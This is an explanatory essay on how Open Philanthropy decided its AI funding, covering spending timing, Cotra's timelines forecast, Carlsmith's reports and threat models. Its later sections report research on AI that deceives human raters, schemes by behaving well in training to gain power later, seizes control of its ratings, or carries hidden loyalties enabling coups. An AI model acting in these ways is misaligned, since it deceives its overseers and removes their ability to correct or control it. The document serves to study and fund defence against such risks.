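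The table also shows why AI and global health can call for different answers. If the field of AI safety is growing and its grants improve each year, waiting can be better than spending now, even when the chance of AI is 7% a year. In global health, opportunities may get worse as the world becomes richer and other donors fund the best projects. A 5% yearly decline in these opportunities almost exactly cancels a 5% return, even without counting the chance of AI.

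Probably the most important thing the formula leaves out is that money may keep some of its value after transformative AI arrives. There might still be poor people to help, or a dangerous transition to manage. If money keeps a fraction v of its value, the last term becomes 1 − h(1 − v). At a 7% yearly chance of transformative AI, a funder who expects money to keep more than about a third of its value should hold it. A funder who expects AI to lead to either extinction or abundance would set v near zero.

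The formula also treats g as outside the funder's control, but grants in a new field can improve partly because somebody paid earlier to train people and start organisations. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy was trying to lay the groundwork for a larger group of people and organisations working on AI risk, so that it would have more to fund later. If every funder waits for the field to grow, g may be close to zero. This is a good reason to make early grants even when the formula favours holding money.

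Finally, the calculation applies only to the next dollar. A funder that held everything would miss this year's best grants, which may be many times better per dollar than its marginal grants. The return on money held back is also uncertain. Berger and Favaloro reported in July 2022 that a fall in the stock market had cut Open Philanthropy's available assets by about 40% since the end of 2021. Recovering that loss would take roughly ten years of 5% growth.

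### The plan to double and then triple giving

Three years after choosing to build a reserve, Open Philanthropy changed course. It recommended over $400 million in 2021. In their review of that year, Karnofsky and Berger aimed to roughly double that amount in 2022 (to more than $800 million) and triple it by 2025 (to more than $1.2 billion). They also planned to hire over 100 people within four years.

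Beliefs about AI explain little of the increase that they described. A large part was for GiveWell's recommendations, which were to receive $300 million for 2021 and, tentatively, $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023. Berger (2021), in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, gave four reasons for this growth:

- GiveWell had found many more cost-effective opportunities and expected to find still more;
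- Open Philanthropy's assets had grown, as had the amount it expected other donors to give to similar work;
- the staff now placed more value on saving lives relative to raising incomes;
- more thorough modelling had led them to lower their bar for GiveWell's recommendations by about 20%.

None of these reasons involves AI. Doubling giving in 2022 would have taken about $400 million more. The planned increase for GiveWell would have supplied $200 million of that, and a new competition to fund outstanding programmes at other foundations would have supplied another $150 million. These sums are only a rough guide, because GiveWell planned to carry over about $110 million of the money it raised in 2021 into 2022. Even so, AI could account for only a limited part of the doubling.

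Long-termist giving was growing too, with major new grants for AI research and open calls for proposals from students and other people early in their careers. Cotra's expectation that spending would peak before transformative AI plausibly explains some of this growth. But Karnofsky and Berger did not justify the overall target by saying that AI would arrive sooner, and they published no separate target for AI. Their plan to triple giving by 2025 was compatible with many beliefs about timelines.

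The fall in the stock market soon changed the plan for GiveWell. In theory its share should have fallen by more than 40%, because its charities can absorb large sums at nearly the same cost-effectiveness, so even a small rise in the required cost-effectiveness rules out many of their grants. But GiveWell was on track to find at least $600 million of strong opportunities in 2022, up from the $430 million Open Philanthropy had expected. Berger and Favaloro cut the planned $500 million by 30%, to $350 million. In October 2023 Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations for the Next Few Years*, committed $300 million over three years, returning annual support to $100 million, the amount chosen in 2020 with the help of Favaloro and Gupta's model.

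## Why did the team begin with when advanced AI would arrive?

Open Philanthropy was holding money back while its new team worked, but nearly every belief behind its AI grants was debatable, and a handful of analysts could not study them all at once. Joe Carlsmith, who joined at the beginning of 2019 and eventually led the team, recalled in his 2025 farewell post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, that the staff had once summed up the hypotheses they were investigating as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

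The four words stand for separate claims:

- "soon" is about AI timelines;
- "fast" is about takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from having substantial economic effects to far exceeding human abilities;
- "big" is about how much AI would speed up economic growth and transform society;
- "bad" is about the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe.

The argument for a large AI programme depends on three claims: that advanced AI will arrive soon, that its effects will be big, and that they could be bad. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. A philanthropist has no need to respond to a machine that arrives next year but changes little, or to a very powerful one that is certain to be safe. The team could therefore have sensibly started with the size of the effects or the risk of harm instead of timing.

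According to Karnofsky's review of 2019, the team began by investigating several questions about the risks of AI. As the staff learned how long each investigation might take, they narrowed their work to one question, whether there was a strong case that transformative AI was reasonably likely within the next couple of decades. When he wrote the review, they had three fairly late-stage drafts on different parts of that question.

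The team narrowed its work because it lacked time. It probably chose this question partly because Karnofsky had estimated in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036, which gave the team a number to test. Timelines also had some measurable inputs, such as the price of computer chips and the cost of training existing systems, whereas asking whether AI would be dangerous meant predicting the behaviour of systems that nobody had built.

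### What depended on the date

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview for his podcast on AI safety research, Daniel Filan (2021) asked Cotra which decisions depended on timelines. She said the most important threshold was whether there was a compelling case that transformative AI had a probability in the tens of percent of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If the staff accepted such a case, they would put more money into AI relative to other existential risks, and more into existential risks relative to other causes.

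Funders who expected AI soon would also make more specific grants. Cotra thought that if transformative AI was 10 or 20 years away, there was a good chance the staff already knew which institutions would play a large role in building it, and even what kind of system they would train. A funder could then pay for research on the dangers of large neural networks built by a few known companies. If transformative AI is 60 years away, it may work entirely differently, and research on the flaws of today's systems could be wasted. The date therefore affected which threats to study, as well as how much to spend and when.

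Filan asked what would have changed if Cotra had found a plausible story for AI in 40 to 80 years but none for the next 30. Cotra said this would have been a bigger change for Open Philanthropy than her actual results, because the staff had already been betting provisionally that AI would arrive within 30 years. They would have become more interested in slow projects, such as working with high school students, trying to influence political parties, or teaching the principles of rationality and effective altruism over a generation. They would also have talked less about AI itself and tried to reach people whose children might become AI researchers in 25 or 30 years, rather than the machine learning researchers and doctoral students of the time.

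Cotra added that a written case would help persuade others. Staff who believed AI might come soon but couldn't explain why would struggle to recruit anyone to work on that assumption.

### How much computing power does a brain need?

The team published three reports on timelines in 2020 and 2021. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) examined how fast a computer would have to be to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, given the right software. This question bears only indirectly on dates. Carlsmith measured speed in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of basic arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a computer performs each second.

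Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and relied mainly on the "mechanistic method", which estimates the computation needed to imitate the signals between brain cells. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. He thought each cell probably fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to model the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He also allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s to model when each of the brain's 10¹¹ nerve cells fires, which gives the same range.

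He compared this result with three other approaches:

- take a part of the brain whose job computers can roughly do already, such as the retina, and scale up;
- use the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit;
- use the amount of communication inside the brain as a guide, an approach he discussed only briefly.

Estimates of the whole brain's computation based on the retina varied widely. In the summary *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) gave 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second from an old estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s from recent neural network models of retinal cells. He put less weight on these estimates.

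Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ was needed at under 10%. He was estimating a sufficient amount, not the minimum. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough for such a bridge but not how few a cleverer builder could use.

In 2020 a graphics chip that performed up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cost roughly $10,000, so ten of them would supply the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in Carlsmith's estimate. A funder could conclude that a lack of fast enough computers was probably not holding back human-level AI. But Carlsmith gave no date for its arrival, and he warned that his estimate did not mean such AI was coming soon. A computer also needs enough memory, and developers have to create the software by training it, which takes far more computation than running it. One image-recognition system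 he cited needed about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and about 10¹⁹ to train.

Carlsmith acknowledged that he wasn't a neuroscientist and said he suspected that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low estimates. The project also grew out of arguments by Amodei, one of the three advisers whose judgement Karnofsky had relied on in 2016, though Carlsmith broadened it considerably and reached his own conclusions. Carlsmith's figures came with sources that an outsider could check, including notes of his conversations with the experts, whereas Karnofsky's list of open problems was unpublished.

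### From a brain to a date

Cotra (2020) released her forecast, which dealt with training, in *Draft report on AI timelines* on the discussion site LessWrong a week after Carlsmith's full report appeared. She asked readers not to share its main graphics widely, because the conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" and might contain errors.

Cotra's report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, estimated when somebody would be able to afford the computation to train a single AI model that would transform the world if people ran many copies of it. By "transform" she meant that economic growth would become ten times as fast, so that the world economy doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25. Transformative AI could arrive earlier than this date by another route, such as a collection of specialised systems, or later if developers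 had enough computing power but lacked suitable data.

She told Filan that she did not extend the trend in what AI can do because people disagree about how to measure it, whereas computation can be counted. She had heard both that advanced AI was 1,000 years away because AI had automated only 0.1% of jobs, and that it was only a few years away because AI had already mastered vision, hearing and language.

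Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the techniques of 2020, and then when a company or government could pay for that much. For the first estimate she used six "biological anchors", which are different ways to guess how much computation training would take, based on the brain or its history. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, published a visual guide to the report in 2022 with the following medians and weights, where a weight is the probability she gave to each anchor.

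| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median operations to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain developing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A model like the brain in size, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
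| Genome | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the brain activity of our ancestors since the first nerve cells | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra left the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

All six anchors use Carlsmith's result, and the lifetime anchor uses it most simply. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ in its first 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. Cotra thought this was far too low an estimate of the computation needed for transformative AI. Human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones at first (a camera is bulkier than an eye), and if so little computation were enough, somebody would probably have built transformative AI already.

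She put most weight on the three neural network anchors. For these, she assumed that the model would be about ten times as large as the brain, because engineers are less efficient than evolution. That means about 10¹⁶ operations for each "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. She then estimated how many examples a model of that size must learn from, and how long each example lasts. If it needs, as a round number, 10¹⁴ examples of about 30 seconds each, training takes 10¹⁴ × 30 × 10¹⁶, or 3 × 10³¹ operations. If each example lasts nine hours, the total is about 3 × 10³⁴, and if each lasts a year, about 3 × 10³⁷. These totals are close to her medians for the three anchors.

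Cotra called the length of an example the "effective horizon length", meaning how long a model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while a model that plays a ten-minute computer game may have to wait until the end. Nobody knew whether learning to do science would be more like the first case or the second. A person takes months to write a paper, but might do it as a long series of small steps, each of which a model could learn separately. Karnofsky reported in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, that technical reviewers found horizon length the most contentious part of the analysis. Some thought Cotra had overestimated the computation needed to learn the important tasks.

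For the second stage, Cotra projected three trends from 2025. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest national economy's output.

If the brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s rather than Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵, the date moves back by roughly five to eight years. While all three trends last, the computation that a project can effectively afford doubles about 1.3 times a year, so it grows tenfold in about two and a half years. After spending reaches its limit, tenfold growth takes about four years. The delay could be longer, because a larger model also needs more examples. A mistake about horizon length probably matters at least as much as this hundredfold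 error about the brain, because horizon length separates the lowest and highest neural network anchors by a factor of about 100,000.

### What the funder could conclude from it

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the results of the 2020 report as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, the year by which Cotra thought it as likely as not to have arrived. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to avoid suggesting too much precision. Epoch AI lists the report's probabilities as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Karnofsky's summary gave about 50% by 2055, a small difference for such a forecast.

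The 15% estimate supported Karnofsky's 2016 claim that advanced AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. It also supported the allocation Open Philanthropy had already chosen, so its effect on that allocation was limited.

Cotra told Filan that she was most confident in the median of her estimate, but that Open Philanthropy cared more about the "left tail", the chance that AI would come early. To test her weights, she gave all six anchors equal weight. The median and the chance of AI within 30 years barely moved, but the chances for the next five and ten years were quite different. She had reduced these near-term chances partly by judgement, for the same reason that she doubted the lifetime anchor. If a transformative model cost only $1 million to train, she thought somebody would almost certainly have trained one. At $30 billion, she was indifferent about whether it would already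 have happened. The adjustment is reasonable, but it means that the near-term chances, which had the greatest influence on grants, rested partly on an intuition about how companies behave.

Karnofsky later defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method very useful. His defence fits this problem because a funder deciding whether AI deserves a large programme needs to know whether advanced AI could plausibly arrive within a few decades, but does not need to choose between 2045 and 2055.

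Cotra has since moved her own dates earlier. The website AI Prophecy Index gives her 2022 median as about 2040, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) she wrote that software forecasts she had made the month before already felt much too conservative.

### A forecast that ignores the technology

An error in Carlsmith's estimate would carry over into Cotra's, so their reports were not independent evidence. Tom Davidson, whom the team hired in 2019, took an approach that did not depend on the brain. In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), he asked how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) would seem to someone who ignored the technical details. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* describes this as an "outside view" based on the history of other technologies and on how increases in researchers' time and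 computing power might speed up progress.

A "prior" is a probability someone holds before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson's priors were "semi-informative" because he used a few facts, such as how long people had been trying. As a simplified example, suppose that when AI research began in 1956, the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300. Each year of failure lowers the estimate slightly. After 64 years without success, the chance of success in the next 16 years, up to 2036, is 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16), or about 4%.

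But calendar years are a poor measure of effort in a growing field. If the next 16 years will contain as much research as the previous 64, they should count as 64 attempts. The chance then becomes 64 ÷ (299 + 64 + 64), or about 15%. The answer depends heavily on whether one counts years, researchers or computing power, and on the 1 in 300 figure, which is a guess based on comparing AI with other ambitious projects.

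Davidson's central estimate was about 8% by 2036. Its main value to a funder was that it relied on few assumptions. Someone who distrusted every comparison between computers and brains could still arrive at a probability close to the one Karnofsky had published in 2016. Davidson's estimate was also well above the 3.3% at which AI and global health were equal in the earlier illustration, although that figure depended on invented inputs. But his method could not show which kind of AI to prepare for, so it offered little help in choosing specific grants.

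Few people outside the organisation would read all of this. In 2021 Karnofsky condensed and extended it in "Most Important Century", a series on his blog, Cold Takes, that includes a summary of Cotra's report. He argued that this century could be the most important in human history, because AI might dramatically speed up science and technology and lead to a deeply unfamiliar future. He focused on a more specific idea than transformative AI, namely AI that could automate essentially all the human work that drives scientific and technological progress. Four of the posts were almost entirely about when such AI would arrive. Karnofsky considered Cotra's forecast the most informative one available, but he trusted it less than forecasts in established fields such as climate science, where many experts had worked for decades.

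### How much warning would a funder get?

How long a funder can wait before acting depends on how quickly AI improves as well as when advanced AI arrives. If AI improves gradually, its effects on jobs and company profits will be obvious for years before it becomes dangerous, and a funder can hold its money until those effects appear. If the change is sudden, there may be no time to train researchers or start organisations after the signs appear.

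In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He built on Cotra's approach, treating computation as the main limit, and also accounted for AI speeding up its own development by doing part of the research on chips and algorithms. He thought there was about a 50% chance that the interval would be shorter than three years.

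The best time to make grants depends partly on the interval between AI that can automate a fifth of cognitive work and transformative AI. Cotra had said in 2021 that the best opportunities to spend money on AI would probably come five or ten years before transformative AI. If the interval is three years, those opportunities come before AI can automate even a fifth of cognitive work, when many people may still doubt that anything dramatic is happening. If it takes five years to train a researcher and build a team around them, a funder that waits for the 20% mark would be two years late with a three-year interval, but would have five years to spare with a ten-year one. Short timelines and a fast takeoff are separate reasons to act early, so even a funder that expects transformative AI in 2060 may need to commit money well before the evidence becomes obvious.

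In her February 2021 question session, Cotra was asked what she must have got wrong if somebody had built transformative AI by 2025. She named the horizon length and the size of the model, and added that she would also have been wrong about how plausible a very sudden takeoff was. She had put weight on the fact that AI was not yet earning much money and that its economic value seemed to be growing fairly smoothly.

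The team gave less space in its public research to how big the effects of advanced AI might be than to how soon it might arrive. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson found it plausible that growth in the richest economies, about 2% a year since 1900, could be ten times as fast by 2100 if AI replaced workers in most jobs. His colleague David Roodman modelled the long-run growth of the world economy. In his review of 2020, Karnofsky wrote that the team was turning to the risks that transformative AI might pose, which Carlsmith later examined in his report on power-seeking AI.

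### Would a different date have changed anything?

In the same question session, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who admired Cotra's report, questioned the value of this kind of research. His own median was about 2032. He thought it very unlikely that he could persuade everyone to move from 2050 to 2032, and wondered whether it would matter much if he did. He reasoned that people choose what to work on mostly by how tractable and neglected a problem is and how well it suits them, so an 18-year difference might be a minor consideration. But he also felt that people who believed in one date when the other was true would probably make big strategic mistakes.

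Cotra replied that the difference was a big deal and would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities. Its staff were already trying to do projects that could convince them that timelines were much shorter than those in her report. She accepted that many people might not change their careers, but thought many others should, especially those just starting out.

The earlier illustrations suggest that she was right about the funder, with one qualification. If the median is 2032, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 is at least 50%, more than three times Cotra's 15%. Other things being equal, the expected benefit of AI grants aimed at that period rises in proportion. This would strengthen the case for shifting money to AI from both biosecurity and near-termist causes, though Open Philanthropy's commitment to worldview diversification would limit the shift.

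The effect on the pace of spending is less clear. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a median of 2050, seen from 2021, implies about 2.4% a year, and a median of 2032 implies about 6.1%. The earlier break-even point of about 4.8%, for a 5% return and grants of steady quality, lies between the two, so moving the median from 2050 to 2032 changes the better choice from waiting to spending now. But if AI grants improve by 10% a year because the field is growing, waiting is still better in both cases. A funder therefore also needs to know how quickly its opportunities are improving to decide whether the new date should change its spending.

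Kokotajlo and Cotra also disagreed about the near-term probability of transformative AI, the part of her forecast that mattered most to the funder. He agreed that the absence of transformative AI in 2021 was a reason to doubt the scenarios in which training it takes the least computation, though perhaps less strongly than she did. But he thought that the recent successes of deep learning, heavy investment by large companies, and some experts' confidence that they were close to AGI were reasons to raise the near-term probability again, and that the two adjustments mostly cancelled out. The calculations in the reports could not settle this. Cotra suggested that for the hardest disagreements of this kind, a good survey of people whose judgement the doubter respected might change more minds than another argument, provided the respondents had heard the best case for both sides and thought hard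 about it.

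## Which dangers from AI should be funded against first?

To choose which projects to pay for, a funder needs a view of what is likely to go wrong with transformative AI, as well as when it will arrive. If the main danger is that people lose control of AI systems with goals of their own, grants to computer scientists who study how to train safer systems may do the most good. If the danger is misuse by criminals or governments, an AI that does exactly what its user wants is part of the problem, so grants for computer security, or for work on rules about who may use the strongest systems, might do more. If AI could upset relations between states, as Amodei suggested in 2015, a funder might look for experts in arms control and diplomacy.

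A funder with a threat model can look for steps toward a catastrophe that somebody could block. Open Philanthropy was making grants against several dangers before its staff had written many threat models. In 2020 its AI grants went to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and to research on adversarial robustness (making AI systems harder to fool with deliberately misleading inputs). Karnofsky wrote in his review of that year that the worldview investigations team, which was turning from timelines to risks, would also assess "what that means for today's priorities".

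### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, took up the danger of losing control. An existential catastrophe need not mean extinction, since a permanent loss of power over our own affairs could also ruin humanity's prospects. He concentrated on AI systems with three properties:

- advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion;
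- agentic planning, meaning that they make and carry out plans to reach objectives, using a model of the world;
- strategic awareness, meaning that their model of the world represents fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people.

Power helps with almost any objective, so an AI with these properties and a flawed objective would have a reason to gain power and stop people from taking it back. Carlsmith compared this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist the cleanup.

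He split the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column below shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
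| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

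Carlsmith based the first number on the team's timelines research and expert opinion, and invited readers to substitute their own estimate. He doubted the second premise mainly because collections of specialised systems might do most of the useful work without any one of them being a planner with strategic awareness.

He found the third premise much harder to judge. Machine learning developers search for a system that performs well on some measure, without directly controlling or understanding its objectives. But a system only needs to behave safely in the situations it will meet, and developers can limit its abilities. Ordinary testing should also reveal many problems, unless the system deceives its testers.

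Carlsmith expected that if the first three premises held, the less responsible developers would use risky systems anyway and pressure others to follow. He hesitated over the fourth premise because he also expected "warning shots", smaller failures that would give the world a chance to respond. The fifth describes a far larger disaster than the fourth, whose $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He admitted he had not thought much about the sixth.

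The product is about 5%. Carlsmith called the number unstable and said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%.

The earlier illustration of how Open Philanthropy might divide its money used an invented 10% chance that transformative AI, if it came, would kill everyone. Carlsmith's premises allow a rough comparison. If systems of the kind he described arrive, the remaining five premises multiply to about 7.9%. His revised estimate implies more than 15%, if the first premise stays at 65%. Carlsmith's estimates cover a different event, since people could lose power without dying, but the invented figure was of the same order of magnitude as the team's own estimates.

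The product is less useful for choosing between grants. Halving any one of the six probabilities halves the total, so the calculation is no reason to prefer technical research, which might lower the third, to policy work, which might lower the fourth or fifth. A funder also needs to know how much each reduction would cost. Carlsmith set aside the questions of which interventions were available and how they compared with work on other issues. He also excluded catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so a funder could not use his figure to decide whether to fund work on loss of control before work on misuse.

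### Does multiplying six numbers make the answer too low?

In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which he posted for comment, Carlsmith (2021) wrote that the work was part of the worldview investigations project but expressed his own views, not Open Philanthropy's. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked reviewers for their own rough probabilities, because even a rough number is clearer than a phrase such as "significant risk".

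Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he praised the report but thought its method pushed the answer down. Someone who breaks a claim into steps and gives each a probability of around 50%, to seem reasonably uncertain, will get about 1.5% with six steps and 12.5% with three, whatever the claim is. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lay between these two figures.

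Soares also argued that the steps are connected. If the first few come true, whatever caused them probably makes the rest more likely too, so the later probabilities should be close to 100%. The same method can also produce pessimism. Suppose that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers handle it competently. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Soares did not hold those numbers himself, but used them to show that the result depends on which outcome is assumed to require all the conditions.

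Carlsmith replied that some claims do require several things to happen. The chance that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should be tiny, and multiplying the probabilities is the right way to see this. He thought the AI argument needed about three steps at minimum: the systems arrive, making them safe is difficult, and people fail to do it. Almost any story of catastrophe would include his last three premises anyway. He also pointed out that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions in Soares's example, so the calculation needs to include some probability of that.

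Carlsmith had already tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also came to about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps did not matter, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six and had tried to keep his answers consistent. Soares ran a similar check. His own probabilities for the six premises multiplied to about 69%, against 77% for three. Splitting the argument lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, far too little to explain the gap between 5% and 77%. Most of that gap came from disagreement about the world. Soares gave 95% to the premise that safe systems would be much harder to build, where Carlsmith gave 35%, and 95% to the final failure, where Carlsmith gave 20%.

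Soares and Carlsmith's disagreement about warning shots matters most for grants. Soares thought few AI systems could do a trillion dollars' worth of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Even if a warning came, he expected governments to waste it, as he thought they were wasting the lesson of the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith thought a sufficiently vivid disaster could lead to research bans and intense international cooperation, and pointed to the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. A funder who agrees with Carlsmith should pay people to prepare policies that governments could adopt after an accident. One who agrees with Soares has more reason to fund safety research and work on restrictions that could take effect before an accident.

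On the Effective Altruism Forum, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, made a wider complaint about published estimates that give only a lower bound, such as the "at least 10%" in Karnofsky's 2016 post. He thought readers remember the lowest number and never learn what the writer believes. Carlsmith answered that inflating a number to be cautious is also a mistake. Another commenter defended Carlsmith's method, arguing that good forecasters often break questions into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

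### How ordinary training could go wrong

Carlsmith's third premise bears most directly on technical grants, and Cotra examined how it might come true. In a 2021 guest post for Karnofsky's blog, she compared people training an AI to a child who inherits a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge the candidates only by how they behave in interviews and trials, and an honest manager, a flatterer and a swindler may all behave well.

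She made her fuller argument in July 2022, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagined a company that trains one large model on many kinds of computer tasks. People rate the model's work, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns high ratings. The model becomes very capable and comes to understand the world, including its raters and the fact that it is in training.

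The raters sometimes mistakenly prefer work that looks good to work that is good. A model that can recognize this can get higher ratings by telling people what they want to hear than by being strictly honest, so training favours a model that does whatever gets the best rating. The company can punish the deceptions it notices, but this may only teach the model to avoid getting caught. The company then puts many copies to work on research, which soon moves too fast for people to follow. Once the copies could overpower their owners, behaving well may no longer be the copies' best way to achieve their goals. A model that aimed for high ratings could seize control of the ratings, and a model with some other goal could remove the people in its way.

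Cotra assumed that companies were racing each other and would take only fairly obvious precautions. Her conclusion was about what would happen by default, and the title leaves room for countermeasures. This makes the argument more useful to a funder than a single probability, because it suggests where to intervene. Researchers could help raters spot mistakes in work too complicated for them to check on their own, or look for signs of deception inside the model instead of relying on its behaviour.

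To address the same problem, Karnofsky published a list of questions he wanted more people to study. In their review of 2021, he and Berger counted these "important and actionable questions on AI alignment" among the team's new work. Alignment here means building AI that tries to do what its designers intended. The questions included how difficult alignment was likely to be, which experiments could change that estimate, and what alignment result would deserve a $1 billion prize. A funder with billions in reserve needed an answer to the last question, and Karnofsky's need to ask it suggests that nobody had yet identified a technical project that could use such a sum well.

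### From scheming to coups

The team then studied specific ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Looking back in 2025, Carlsmith grouped this research under "AI bad", along with his own report on power-seeking and Cotra's on takeover. In 2023 he published a long report on scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. He put the chance of scheming at roughly 25% if developers used ordinary methods to train AI systems that had goals and were sophisticated enough to scheme. Testing a system and releasing it only if it behaves well, the most obvious safety measure, would not stop a schemer.

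The 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, took up a danger that Carlsmith had left out in 2021. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems can do that work, a small group might not need anyone else's consent. The report described three ways in which this could happen:

- leaders replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them;
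- somebody builds hidden loyalties into AI systems that others then come to rely on;
- a few people get exclusive access to the abilities that a coup requires, such as planning or cyberattacks.

This threat model changes which grants look useful. An AI that perfectly obeys a head of state is a success by the standards of some alignment research, but it makes the first kind of coup easier. Preventing that calls for rules about whom an AI may obey, limits on access, and outsiders who can see how companies and governments use their systems. The second kind of coup overlaps with scheming, since a method that finds an AI's concealed goals might also find a concealed loyalty. A funder unsure which danger is larger could reasonably start with research that helps against both.

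### Did the research decide the grants?

The clearest link between the team's reports and a grant programme is a call for proposals that Open Philanthropy issued in October 2021, for research on aligning systems built from large neural networks. Nick Beckstead, who first led the worldview team, wrote its statement of background beliefs with a colleague, Asya Bergal. Open Philanthropy's draft *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021) includes the claim that AI might plausibly do the vast majority of productive work more cheaply than people later this century. A footnote cites Cotra's report on timelines, two reports by Davidson, and Karnofsky's blog series. The request cites Carlsmith's draft for the claims that AI might seek power and that companies might use unsafe systems because they are cheaper or easier to build.

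The call offered up to $1 million per project for work in four directions:

- measuring and forecasting risks;
- improving the feedback that people give to AI systems;
- interpretability, which means working out how a neural network reaches its results;
- making AI truthful and honest.

It also listed ways in which training with human feedback could fail, including a model that deceives its evaluators and one that behaves well only until it is released. These failures closely resemble the steps in the argument Cotra published the following year. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (Bergal, 2021) lists Cotra as a co-author of the direction on human feedback and Jacob Steinhardt, one of Karnofsky's technical advisers in 2016, as a co-author of the direction on measuring risks.

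In the draft, the team's reports supported the general case for the programme more than the choice of research directions. A funder could want better interpretability whether the chance of catastrophe was 5% or 77%. Beckstead and Bergal also drew on outside work about the failures themselves, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives the total awarded in April 2022 as about $16.6 million, while Open Philanthropy's page of the same title gives about $14.5 million.

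Cotra, who later ran the technical grants, has described a looser connection for the period as a whole. She later told 80,000 Hours that most decisions on technical grants between 2015 and 2022 were based on rules of thumb such as "This person's a cool researcher and they care about AI safety." She thought this was reasonable, but she had wanted an explanation of which critical problem each line of research addressed, why it might succeed, and what success would mean. Open Philanthropy never had a strategy that detailed. Interpretability research, for instance, seemed a fair bet, but nobody had explained how it would lead to a particular technique and how that technique would fit into a plan to prevent an AI takeover.

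The 2021 call partly met her standard. Applicants had to explain how their results would help avoid the failures that Beckstead and Bergal had named, and the staff promised to examine these answers critically. This put much of the burden on the applicants, who knew their own projects but could not compare them with every other use of the money.

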